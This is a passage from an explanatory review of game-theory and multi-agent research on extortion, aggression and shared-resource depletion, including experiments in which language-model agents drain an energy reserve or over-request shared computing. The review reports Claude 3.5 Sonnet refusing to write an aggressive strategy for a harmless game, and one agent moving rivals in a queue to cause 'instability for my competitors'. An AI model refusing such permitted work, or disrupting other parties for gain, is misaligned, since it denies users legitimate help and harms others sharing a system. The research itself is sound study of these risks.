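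| Chance that a round is the last | Equivalent discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash: moves that were cooperative | GPT-4o mini: moves that were cooperative | Gemini copies at the end | GPT-4o mini copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

At continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, defecting against a retaliator doesn't pay, and both models mostly cooperated. At 0.25 it does pay. Constant defection against Grim Trigger is worth 5.33, while constant cooperation is worth only 4. Gemini switched to defecting almost every time and filled two thirds of the final population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and disappeared. The only other survivor was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection and then copies its partner. By the end, nearly every encounter must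 have been a mutual defection worth 1 to each side, so the aggression that won the tournament was also collectively self-defeating. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the difference between two copies and three in the first row means little, but the collapse in the last row is hard to attribute to chance.

In theory, a known last round removes the threat of retaliation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both agents defect there. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither can be punished for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of such a game, and that cooperation becomes feasible when the players don't know how long the game will last.

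Language models follow this logic only partly. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) told three models that they would play exactly ten rounds. In most conditions the models defected more in the last two rounds than in the first eight, but they did not abandon cooperation from the start.

### Extortion

Retaliation can also help an aggressor. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can use retaliation to take the larger share of the gains from cooperation, and that an opponent interested only in its own payoff does best by cooperating.

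A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the 1 it would get from mutual defection. An extortion strategy holds its own surplus at a fixed multiple of the opponent's. With a factor of 3, this means

own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

The extortioner can enforce this relation alone, whatever its opponent does. It needs to remember only the last round, and it cooperates in the next one with a probability that depends on what both players just did. These probabilities give a factor of 3:

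| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Own surplus − 3 × opponent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The column of changes counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so an extortioner that has just cooperated, and will cooperate again with probability 22/26, shows a change of −4/26. In every row, the change is the number in the last column divided by 26. Over a long match the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore also average zero, which makes the extortioner's surplus three times its opponent's. *The Evolution of Extortion in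 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) proves the general result in this way.

If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The opponent then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73, which makes their surpluses 0.91 and 2.73. No other strategy earns the opponent more than 1.91. Compared with steady mutual cooperation, the opponent loses 1.09 a round and the extortioner gains 0.73.

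The scheme works only against an opponent that gives in. When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Both therefore average 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so once that happens, both defect in every later round.

Extortion turns the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma into something like Chicken. Each cell below shows the row strategy's average payoff over a long match.

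| | Against an extortioner | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 |

Extortion earns more than cooperation while it is rare, but loses this advantage once extortioners make up four ninths of the population, where both strategies average 2.52. But an unconditional defector in that population would get 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each extortioner, averaging 3.22, so defectors would spread.

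### Winning matches and losing the population

In a long match, an extortioner never does worse than its opponent. Extortion may still fail to spread through a population, because a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) shows that no extortion strategy with a finite factor is evolutionarily stable. In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3, everyone averages 1. A lone unconditional cooperator would average 1.91, the highest score in the population, even though it would lose every match.

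Adami and Hintze also tested a coercive strategy, closely related to extortion, that fixes its opponent's average payoff at 2. They set it against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0. The coercive strategy won these matches, with an average payoff of 2.45 to 2. But Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players earned 3 when they played each other, while coercive players earned only 2. In the equations for a large population, the coercive strategy died out even when 90 per cent of players used it at the start.

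Coercive players can do better if they recognise one another, for instance by a tag, and cooperate among themselves while coercing everyone else. Against unconditional defectors, they take over if they start with more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors also cooperate among themselves, the coercive players need more than 69 per cent. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because others can copy the tag or learn to recognise their own kind as well. Copies of one AI program might find it easy to identify each other, but so would their rivals' copies.

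Hilbe and colleagues found two further exceptions. The first is a very small population, where holding down a few rivals' payoffs can matter more than earning a good payoff. In their version of the game, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always outscores extortion in direct competition once the population has more members than the extortion factor plus one. Extortion with a factor of 3 therefore loses to it in any population larger than four. When they let new players use any strategy based on the previous round, evolution stopped favouring extortion once the population reached about ten members.

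Even in larger populations, extortioners can have a lasting effect by helping cooperation begin. An extortioner and an unconditional defector earn the same when they meet, so extortioners can spread among defectors by chance. Once defectors are rare, cooperative strategies outperform and replace the extortioners.

Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or hosts and their microbes, because extortioners on the same side never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and microbes that adapted at different speeds. The faster microbes gained at first by adjusting to whatever their hosts did, but the hosts then evolved extortion and in one case ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The hosts had to adapt slowly for this to work, because once an extortioner's opponents cooperate unconditionally, it can earn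 still more by always defecting, and if it does, they no longer have a reason to cooperate.

People can lose out to an extortionate opponent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

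AI agents can discover extortion without being told about it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took account of how others learn came to extort simpler learners, with policies similar to Press and Dyson's. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues first trained an agent against a wide range of simple strategies until it could work out the best reply within a single game of 100 rounds. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which was exploitable because it adapted to its opponent.

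When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have stayed at mutual defection, but each of these agents adapted to the other's pressure to cooperate. If the agents knew from the start of a game whom they were facing, training ended in mutual defection, so recognition had the opposite effect from the one in Adami and Hintze's model. This was apparently because the agents no longer needed to adapt during the game, so an extortioner could not influence their behavior.

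### Aggressive strategies written by language models

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic test of how strategies written by language models fare in an evolving population. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for plain-language strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). ChatGPT-4o turned these into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. They did this with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The self-critique prompt also had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The story prompt presented the dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then asked the model to adapt its plan to the game.

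To find out which attitude would spread, the team used a Moran process, which simulates competition in a population of fixed size, in this case 12 players. In each step, every player played a match against every other, using a strategy drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. The simulation then picked one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until all 12 players had the same attitude. If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, one that began with a third of the players would take over in a third of the runs, so the starting share is the baseline for each result.

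With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55, but the aggressors would have earned 3.00 by cooperating. When aggressors began as a third of the players, they took over in only 14 per cent of runs. When they began as two thirds, they took over in 66 per cent, nearly the same as their starting share. In a mostly aggressive population, a cooperator did worse than the aggressors around it, because it earned 1.55 against them while they earned 1.81 against each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies were weaker, taking over in 4 per cent and 36 per cent of runs from the same starting shares.

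Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) extended the test to four newer models, with the same numbers of strategies, rounds and players but 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the three kinds of opponent weighted equally.

| Model | Aggressive, default | Cooperative, default | Ratio | Aggressive, self-critique | Cooperative, self-critique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
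| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 2.62 | 60% | 2.65 | 2.90 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 2.41 | 51% | 1.93 | 2.37 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.26 | 2.80 | 81% | 2.33 | 2.52 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.06 | 2.32 | 45% | 1.25 | 2.16 | 58% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 45 per cent of what its cooperative ones did, and the scores from individual pairings show that the cooperative strategies retaliated. Aggressive strategies averaged 1.079 points per round against cooperative ones, which averaged 1.074 in return. Over 1,000 rounds that is a difference of five points, the value of a single unanswered defection. After that, both sides must have defected almost all the time, while pairs of cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points per round.

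Self-critique narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies for all four models. Claude's aggressive strategies gained more than a point a round, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's gained only 0.07, and its gap narrowed mainly because its cooperative strategies lost 0.28.

### Noise and an aggressive majority

Zúñiga Bolívar also ran the Moran process with an aggressive majority and with noise, a 10 per cent chance each round that a player's move would flip. The next table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three prompts.

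| Population | Aggressors at the start | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33% | 2–23% | 2–24% | 14–27% | 2–12% |
| Balanced, with noise | 33% | 24–29% | 20–40% | 31–36% | 14–31% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 12–59% | 24–65% | 36–62% | 22–46% |
| Aggressive majority, with noise | 67% | 60–64% | 61–77% | 63–70% | 52–66% |

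Without noise, aggressive strategies finished below their starting share in every case, even when they began with a two-thirds majority. When they began with a majority, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 12 per cent of runs with the default prompt and in 59 per cent with self-critique. However, takeovers by the self-critiqued strategies would have done far less damage, because these strategies, though labelled aggressive, could still cooperate much of the time and earned 2.43 a round against one another, compared with 1.00 for the originals.

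Noise raised the aggressive share for every model, prompt and starting population. In most cases the final share was close to the starting share, so noise removed aggression's disadvantage without giving it a clear advantage. When the simulation started with an aggressive majority, three of the twelve model-prompt combinations finished above 67 per cent, at 77, 73 and 70, although the paper's text reports only two. The 70 per cent result could be due to chance.

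Noise weakens retaliation in two ways. Willis and colleagues suggest that it hides aggression, because players cannot be sure that a defection was deliberate. It also makes retaliators punish one another for accidents. When two Tit for Tat players occasionally make mistakes, one accidental defection starts a chain of alternating retaliation that only another mistake can change. In the long run, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3. In the original test, adding noise reduced the payoff that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned from one another from 2.99 to 2.07.

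One weakness of the May study is that a model from each company converted that company's strategies into programs, so poor coding could have made aggression look less effective than it was. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test in August with four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies. Aggression again did badly in balanced populations without noise, taking over in 1 to 23 per cent of runs. With the default prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned 43 per cent of what its cooperative strategies earned, the lowest ratio in either study.

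The Chinese models' strategies were less robust in the hardest condition, which combined noise with an aggressive majority. Aggressive agents finished above their 67 per cent starting share in six of the twelve combinations, with a high of 80 per cent. Starting from a majority, Qwen3-Max's uncompromising aggressors took over in 19 per cent of runs without noise and 77 per cent with it. Aggression that does poorly without noise may therefore still succeed in a system where agents sometimes make mistakes.

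Populations of 12 are also small. In the earlier study of hundreds of agents, larger groups had less cooperative outcomes, though that study used cultural evolution instead of a Moran process.

### Weak strategies or weak authors

Aggression may have scored badly in these tests because it is a poor way to play or, as Willis and colleagues allow, because the models write aggressive strategies poorly. The models' aggressive strategies also did badly in a tournament against 11 standard programs written by people, though the researchers caution that other opponents might have suited those strategies better. They conclude that the models are better at writing cooperative strategies. Reluctance may also have contributed, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers, and the team had to change the setting to commercial engineering.

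In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), cooperative programs written by language models did well in evolutionary simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because strategies like Tit for Tat are effective and simple to write. But in the Coin Game, where a program has to account for positions and timing, agents with a plain payoff-maximising objective dominated.

Better-written aggressive programs could gain only so much against opponents that retaliate. Over 1,000 rounds against Tit for Tat, the highest average score a program can get is 3.002 per round, by cooperating 999 times and defecting in the last round. Willis and colleagues found that most of the cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed Tit for Tat. Against such opponents, aggressive programs can score higher only by being less aggressive, which self-critique often made them. With the default prompt,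 Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, but after self-critique the difference was 16 percentage points.

The tests also measured how well aggressive strategies do on average, rather than how well the best one does. Each player draws a new strategy at random for every match, so the Moran process selects among attitudes rather than individual programs. One excellent aggressive program would raise the average for its attitude by only a twenty-fifth of its own advantage. In a real market, everyone could copy that program and ignore the other 24.

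Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give some idea of what such a program might do. They ran a tournament of 204 strategies, and these four show how little winning matches had to do with the final ranking:

| Strategy | Matches won | Average payoff per round | Rank by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
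| Tit for Tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Unconditional defection | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

Extortion and unconditional defection were excellent strategies for beating individual opponents, but they were among the worst for earning a high payoff, which made them self-defeating for an individual agent whose goal was a high payoff. The top strategies, which their designers had trained to maximise payoff, cooperated with one another but extorted many of the weaker entrants. Aggression increased a program's payoff when it was used only on opponents that tolerated it.

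## When competition exhausts a shared resource

Retaliation is a poor safeguard for what economists call a common-pool resource, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one takes leaves less for the rest. Agents that draw on the same reserve or server often cannot see who took too much, so they don't know whom to retaliate against. Whatever one agent leaves may also go to another. But taking too much can reduce what the taker gets later, so depletion might deter overuse even when other agents cannot.

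### How a reserve runs down

Researchers often model renewal with the logistic rule. If *S* is the current stock, *K* the capacity and *r* the renewal rate, the stock grows in one period by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

The stock grows slowly when it is nearly empty, because little is left to grow from, and when it is nearly full, because it has little room. Growth peaks when the stock is at half of capacity, where it equals *rK*/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take each period without running the resource down.

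This example uses figures from the energy-reserve study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts at 30. In the scarcest of the main conditions, *r* is 0.611, so renewal peaks at 9.17 kWh a round, while the four users together want 11. Suppose they take all 11 every round, put nothing back, and cause no wear to the reserve.

| Round | Stock at start | Renewal | Withdrawal | Stock at end |
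|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.17 | 11 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 9.13 | 11 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 9.03 | 11 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 8.54 | 11 | 19.7 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 7.39 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 4.45 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.13 | 3.05 | 0 |

The reserve loses 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, although nobody takes more than before. After the tenth round nothing is left to renew, so the reserve stays empty unless someone refills it.

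To prevent this, the four users need to give up only 1.83 kWh a round between them, or 0.46 each. Once the reserve is empty, each loses the full 2.75 kWh it used to draw, six times as much. After 11 rounds, users who take everything have still received more energy in total than users who hold back, but they fall behind in the twelfth.

Taking exactly the maximum sustainable yield leaves no margin for error. If the stock slips to 29, a fixed withdrawal of 9.17 slightly exceeds renewal, and the decline begins again. A withdrawal of 8 is much safer. Renewal equals 8 at two stock levels, 19.3 and 40.7. If the stock is above 19.3, it settles at 40.7, and if it is below 19.3, it runs out. As withdrawals rise from 8 to 9.17, the two levels converge at 30. Above 9.17, withdrawals exceed renewal at every stock level, so a small increase in use can cause a healthy stock to run out.

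Taking a fixed amount from a shared resource is more dangerous than taking a fixed share, because a fixed amount doesn't fall when the stock does. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated fishery in which language-model agents catch a given share of the stock for a given effort, so catches shrink as fish become scarce. In the energy reserve, a first withdrawal of 11 kWh is 28 per cent of what is there that night. If users kept taking 28 per cent, the reserve would settle at about 21.7 kWh and yield 8.5 kWh a round. They would get less than they could have had, but the resource would survive.

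### Four agents and an energy reserve

In the experiment, four copies of one language model played households that both produce and use electricity. Each household had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it could switch off. It could store energy in its own battery, contribute some to the reserve, and request energy back. If requests exceeded what was in the reserve, every household got the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the grid at a high price.

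Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own electricity service going and a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you". It contained no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected renewal, but they could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

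Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each combination of three model families and six conditions ten times, for a total of 180 runs. The four main conditions differed only in the renewal rate, which was set so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of its most productive level at the end of each night. A gap of 0.5 means that the reserve fell short of that level by half, on average.

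| Model | Demand 0.8 × peak renewal | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × | 1.2 ×, greater reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three families kept the reserve healthy while renewal could cover demand and ran it down once renewal fell short. The change was sharp. Within each family, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. So neither habit nor a quirk in the instructions explains why the agents drained the reserve.

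At 1.2, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. On average this happened in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT, later than in the simplified example, where users had no charged batteries and made no contributions. The agents never restored the reserve. Having protected their own service early on, they later bought more electricity from the grid. Their purchases averaged 17 to 40 kWh per run, compared with 0.5 to 6.5 when demand only matched peak renewal, and at least 93 per cent came in the second half.

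Greater reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell by more than three quarters. The changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance. On average, all three families still drew the reserve below its most productive level.

The sixth condition tested whether slow recovery was the cause. It raised the renewal rate to 0.90 and demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept demand at 1.2 times peak renewal. The gaps grew to 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok, so faster renewal did not narrow them when demand rose with it.

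### What selfish but patient users would do

In the textbook tragedy of the commons, each rational agent gains by taking more, so the resource is depleted unless someone regulates it. To check whether the energy reserve fit this pattern, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In the planner benchmark, a single decision-maker chooses one policy for all four households that is best for them as a group. In the open-access benchmark, each household considers only its own interests, and the calculation searches for a point at which none could do noticeably better by changing its policy alone. Both benchmarks count a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off, and both discount later rounds.

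With a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks preserved the reserve in every main condition. The planner's success shows that depletion was avoidable. The open-access result is more surprising, because it means that selfish households would have preserved the reserve too, if they had cared enough about later rounds. When the discount factor was lower, open access failed:

| Discount factor | Open-access reserve gap, demand 1.1 × peak renewal | Open-access reserve gap, demand 1.2 × peak renewal |
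|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 and above | 0 | 0 |

The language models' gaps match those of households with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. The small difference from 0.95 compounds over time, so a loss 12 rounds ahead counts for 54 per cent of its full weight at 0.95 but only 28 per cent at 0.90.

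In the simplified reserve, a patient user can do better by holding back even if the others never retaliate. Suppose that all four users hold back 0.46 kWh a round, which keeps the stock at 30, and that one then returns to taking its full 2.75 while the others don't react. Total withdrawals now exceed peak renewal by only 0.46, so the reserve lasts until round 22. The user gains 0.46 kWh in each of the first 21 rounds and then loses up to 2.29 in every later round. It comes out ahead only if its discount factor is below about 0.92. Running out the reserve has much the same effect as the punishment for defection in Grim Trigger, except that the three users who held back suffer as much as the one who didn't.

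The results therefore suggest short-sightedness rather than an unavoidable tragedy. But "short-sighted" describes the path of the reserve, not the models' internal reasoning. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out, limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, and failure to coordinate could all produce the same path. Nor does a single degree of impatience fit all the results. In the fast-renewal condition, open access with a discount factor of 0.90 gives a gap of only 0.193, far below the models' 0.63 to 0.72. The benchmarks are also limited because they consider only policies that contribute, request and switch off constant fractions, and because the open-access solution is approximate.

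An older result fits the idea that agents fail to consider what happens if everyone does the same. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, had groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as a lake of fish, with time to talk and reflect between harvests. Most groups failed to preserve it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the groups cooperated better when the prompt stated the consequence, for example that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. GovSim tested models that are now well out of date, so its failure rate is mainly of historical interest. But the energy study shows that newer models still have the problem, at least small and inexpensive ones.

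### Requests that crowd one another out

Patience cannot solve the problem in the same way when a resource renews completely every round, because overuse then has no lasting effect on the stock. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such a case. Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing capacity per round. Each requests between 2 and 8 units and does better work the more it gets. If the requests total 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they total more, each gets

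request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five agents request 8, the total is 40, the bracket equals one half, and each agent gets 8 × 1/4 = 2. Because the bracket is squared, the server delivers only 10 of its 20 units. Ordinary rationing in proportion to requests would have delivered all 20, so each agent would have received 4 and the inflated requests would have done no harm.

| Situation | Total requested | The agent that differs gets | Each other agent gets | Total delivered |
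|---|---|---|---|---|
| All request 4 | 20 | – | 4 | 20 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 24 | 5.56 | 2.78 | 16.7 |
| One requests 4, the others 8 | 36 | 1.23 | 2.47 | 11.1 |
| All request 8 | 40 | – | 2 | 10 |

An agent that over-requests while the others show restraint raises its share from 4 to 5.56. An agent that shows restraint while the others over-request cuts its share from 2 to 1.23, and part of what it gives up goes to the others. An agent that cares only about computing power should therefore request 8 whatever the others do. This is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which over-requesting is collectively self-defeating but no agent gains by stopping alone.

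The example of five requests for 8 illustrates the rule and is not a measured result. In the experiment, Huang and colleagues also told the agents to avoid triggering the cut, and varied how much weight that instruction had. The server lost the most capacity when the prompt put the agent's own work first. It lost less when the prompt put the limit first or didn't rank the two goals, but losses continued in both cases. Each round, the agents received a report of the losses from over-requesting, yet some still refused to lower their requests and counted on the others to do so.

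The flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiment is a more extreme example. The agents made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so when one agent has a bad idea, nearly all of them have it at once. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work together, and 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents built on different models might behave less alike, but they would still have an incentive to ask too often.

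The agents wasted an enormous number of requests, but the figures don't show how many jobs they lost as a result. Anthropic gives no job count for a comparable run in which agents took turns, and the system might not have had room for many more than 117 jobs.

These failures came from agents taking too much, not from hostility. The computing agents come closest to aggression, because an agent that requests too much takes part of its gain from the others' shares. But they could not target a particular rival, and the harm to others was a side effect of requesting more for themselves.

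In a different experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents, A, B and C, each needed 10 hours on a single processor, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A used this power after its first stage in four of six trials, and never used it to help B. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate until the cheap hours ran out, which left B unable to finish. In some cases A described the move as a way to gain an ally, but in others it noted, "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me." Although A was deliberately disrupting its rivals, no processor capacity went to waste.

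### When scarcity changes the incentives

In the cases discussed so far, the rewards for taking more stayed the same as the resource declined. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens when the agents' behaviour changes the resource and the resource in turn changes which behaviour is most rewarding.

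When the resource is full, agents in their model play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so defection pays. When it is depleted, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting swap places, so cooperation pays: mutual cooperation brings 5, and even cooperating with a defector brings 1 instead of 0. Between these extremes the payoffs are a weighted average. Let *x* be the share of agents that cooperate and *n* the state of the resource, from 0 for depleted to 1 for full. If cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the two change as follows:

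- cooperators: in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*)
- resource: *n*(1 − *n*)(3*x* − 1)

Only the last bracket in each line can change sign. Cooperation spreads when the resource is less than half full and declines when it is more than half full. The resource recovers when more than a third of the agents cooperate and deteriorates when fewer do.

The result is an endless cycle. When the resource is plentiful, defectors multiply until too few cooperators are left to maintain it. Once it declines past the halfway point, cooperation becomes the better strategy again. Cooperators then spread and the resource recovers, which again favors defection. Defection is self-limiting in this model because it damages the resource in every cycle, not because defectors clash with each other.

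With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die away, depending on two ratios that Weitz and colleagues compare. The first, for a full resource, is the advantage of defecting against a defector divided by the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. The second, for a depleted resource, is the advantage of cooperating with a defector divided by the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator. If the first ratio is larger, the swings grow, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme.

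In one example, the ratios are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the full resource and 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 for the depleted one, so the swings grow. They would die away if the advantage of cooperating with a defector on a depleted resource rose from 0.25 to more than 0.75. The most important incentive is therefore the reward for starting to restore a depleted resource while others are still exploiting it. Rewarding an agent for cooperating only after others already do would not have the same effect.

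The recovery depends on the assumptions that depletion makes restraint more profitable and that the resource can always grow back. In the equations, *n* can come very close to zero but never reaches it. But the energy reserve could reach zero, and then only the agents' own contributions could renew it.

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) describes later models in which the resource can renew, decay or tip from one state to another by itself. In the original model, the cycles persist whether agents change their strategies quickly or slowly compared with the resource. But the relative speed can be critical to the outcome when the resource also changes by itself, as it is in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. A rule that keeps slowly adapting users in balance with a resource may therefore not work for users that adapt much faster.

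### Selection for ever heavier use

If scarcity does not reward restraint, overuse can continue until nothing is left. Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for a process in which natural selection drives a viable population to extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a simple model of it. Consumers live on a resource that cannot sustain itself once it becomes too sparse, like a species whose members can no longer find mates. The growth rate of a rare type of consumer that harvests with intensity *s* is

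*esN* − *m* − *cC*.

Here *N* is the density of the resource, *e* is how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring, *m* is their natural death rate, and *cC* is the extra deaths from crowding when the density of consumers is *C*. Every consumer faces the same *N* and *C*, so one that harvests more intensively always grows faster, however scarce the resource becomes.

If we leave out the crowding term for simplicity, a consumer type's population holds steady when the resource density *N* = *m*/(*es*). A type that harvests twice as intensively can live on a resource half as dense. It keeps the resource at a level where the gentler type starves, so it wins without attacking. A gentler mutant cannot then spread, because it eats less and leaves more food for its rivals.

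As harvesting intensifies, the system approaches a tipping point, as the energy reserve does when withdrawals rise. With crowding, the population has two equilibria. It returns to one after a small disturbance, and the other marks the threshold past which it can't recover. Selection for more intense harvesting moves the two closer until they merge and disappear. The resource and its consumers then die out suddenly, even though harvesting increased gradually.

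Without crowding, selection consistently favours whichever type can live on the least. Parvinen and Dieckmann show that this apparent improvement can destroy a population, which biologists had reason to think impossible. Consumer and resource numbers swing more and more widely, until one swing takes the resource below the density it needs to survive.

A population can also evolve to extinction by contributing too little to a common good, not only by consuming too much food. In the model in *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators*, when contributions bring too small a return, selection favours contributing less and less until the population is too small to sustain itself.

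Evolutionary suicide is the most complete form of collective self-defeat, yet a consumer would not have left more offspring by consuming less at any stage before the collapse. The evidence for it is mostly theoretical. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that it appears in a wide range of ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in living populations.

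Agents that copy the highest earner could increase their harvests in the same way. Copying need not exhaust the resource if overuse lowers an agent's own earnings. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, agents can imitate successful neighbours and also give up some of their earnings to punish those who take too much. In a test with simple rule-based agents, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15.

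### Weapons and a shared biosphere

Real conflicts can combine hostility with overuse of a shared resource. *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, by Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, simulates both. Between 5 and 30 agents, all run by GPT-4o-mini, build up sustainable industry, polluting industry or military power for up to 100 turns. They share a biosphere that starts with 2,000 units. Attacking a neighbour uses up military power on both sides, and if the attacker has any left, it takes over the neighbour's industry. Polluting industry and military power wear down the biosphere every turn, and if it runs out, all the agents lose.

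Military power damages the shared resource even if its owner never attacks. An arms race is therefore itself a form of over-appropriation, and an agent that arms only because it fears its neighbours contributes to it as much as one that plans to conquer them.

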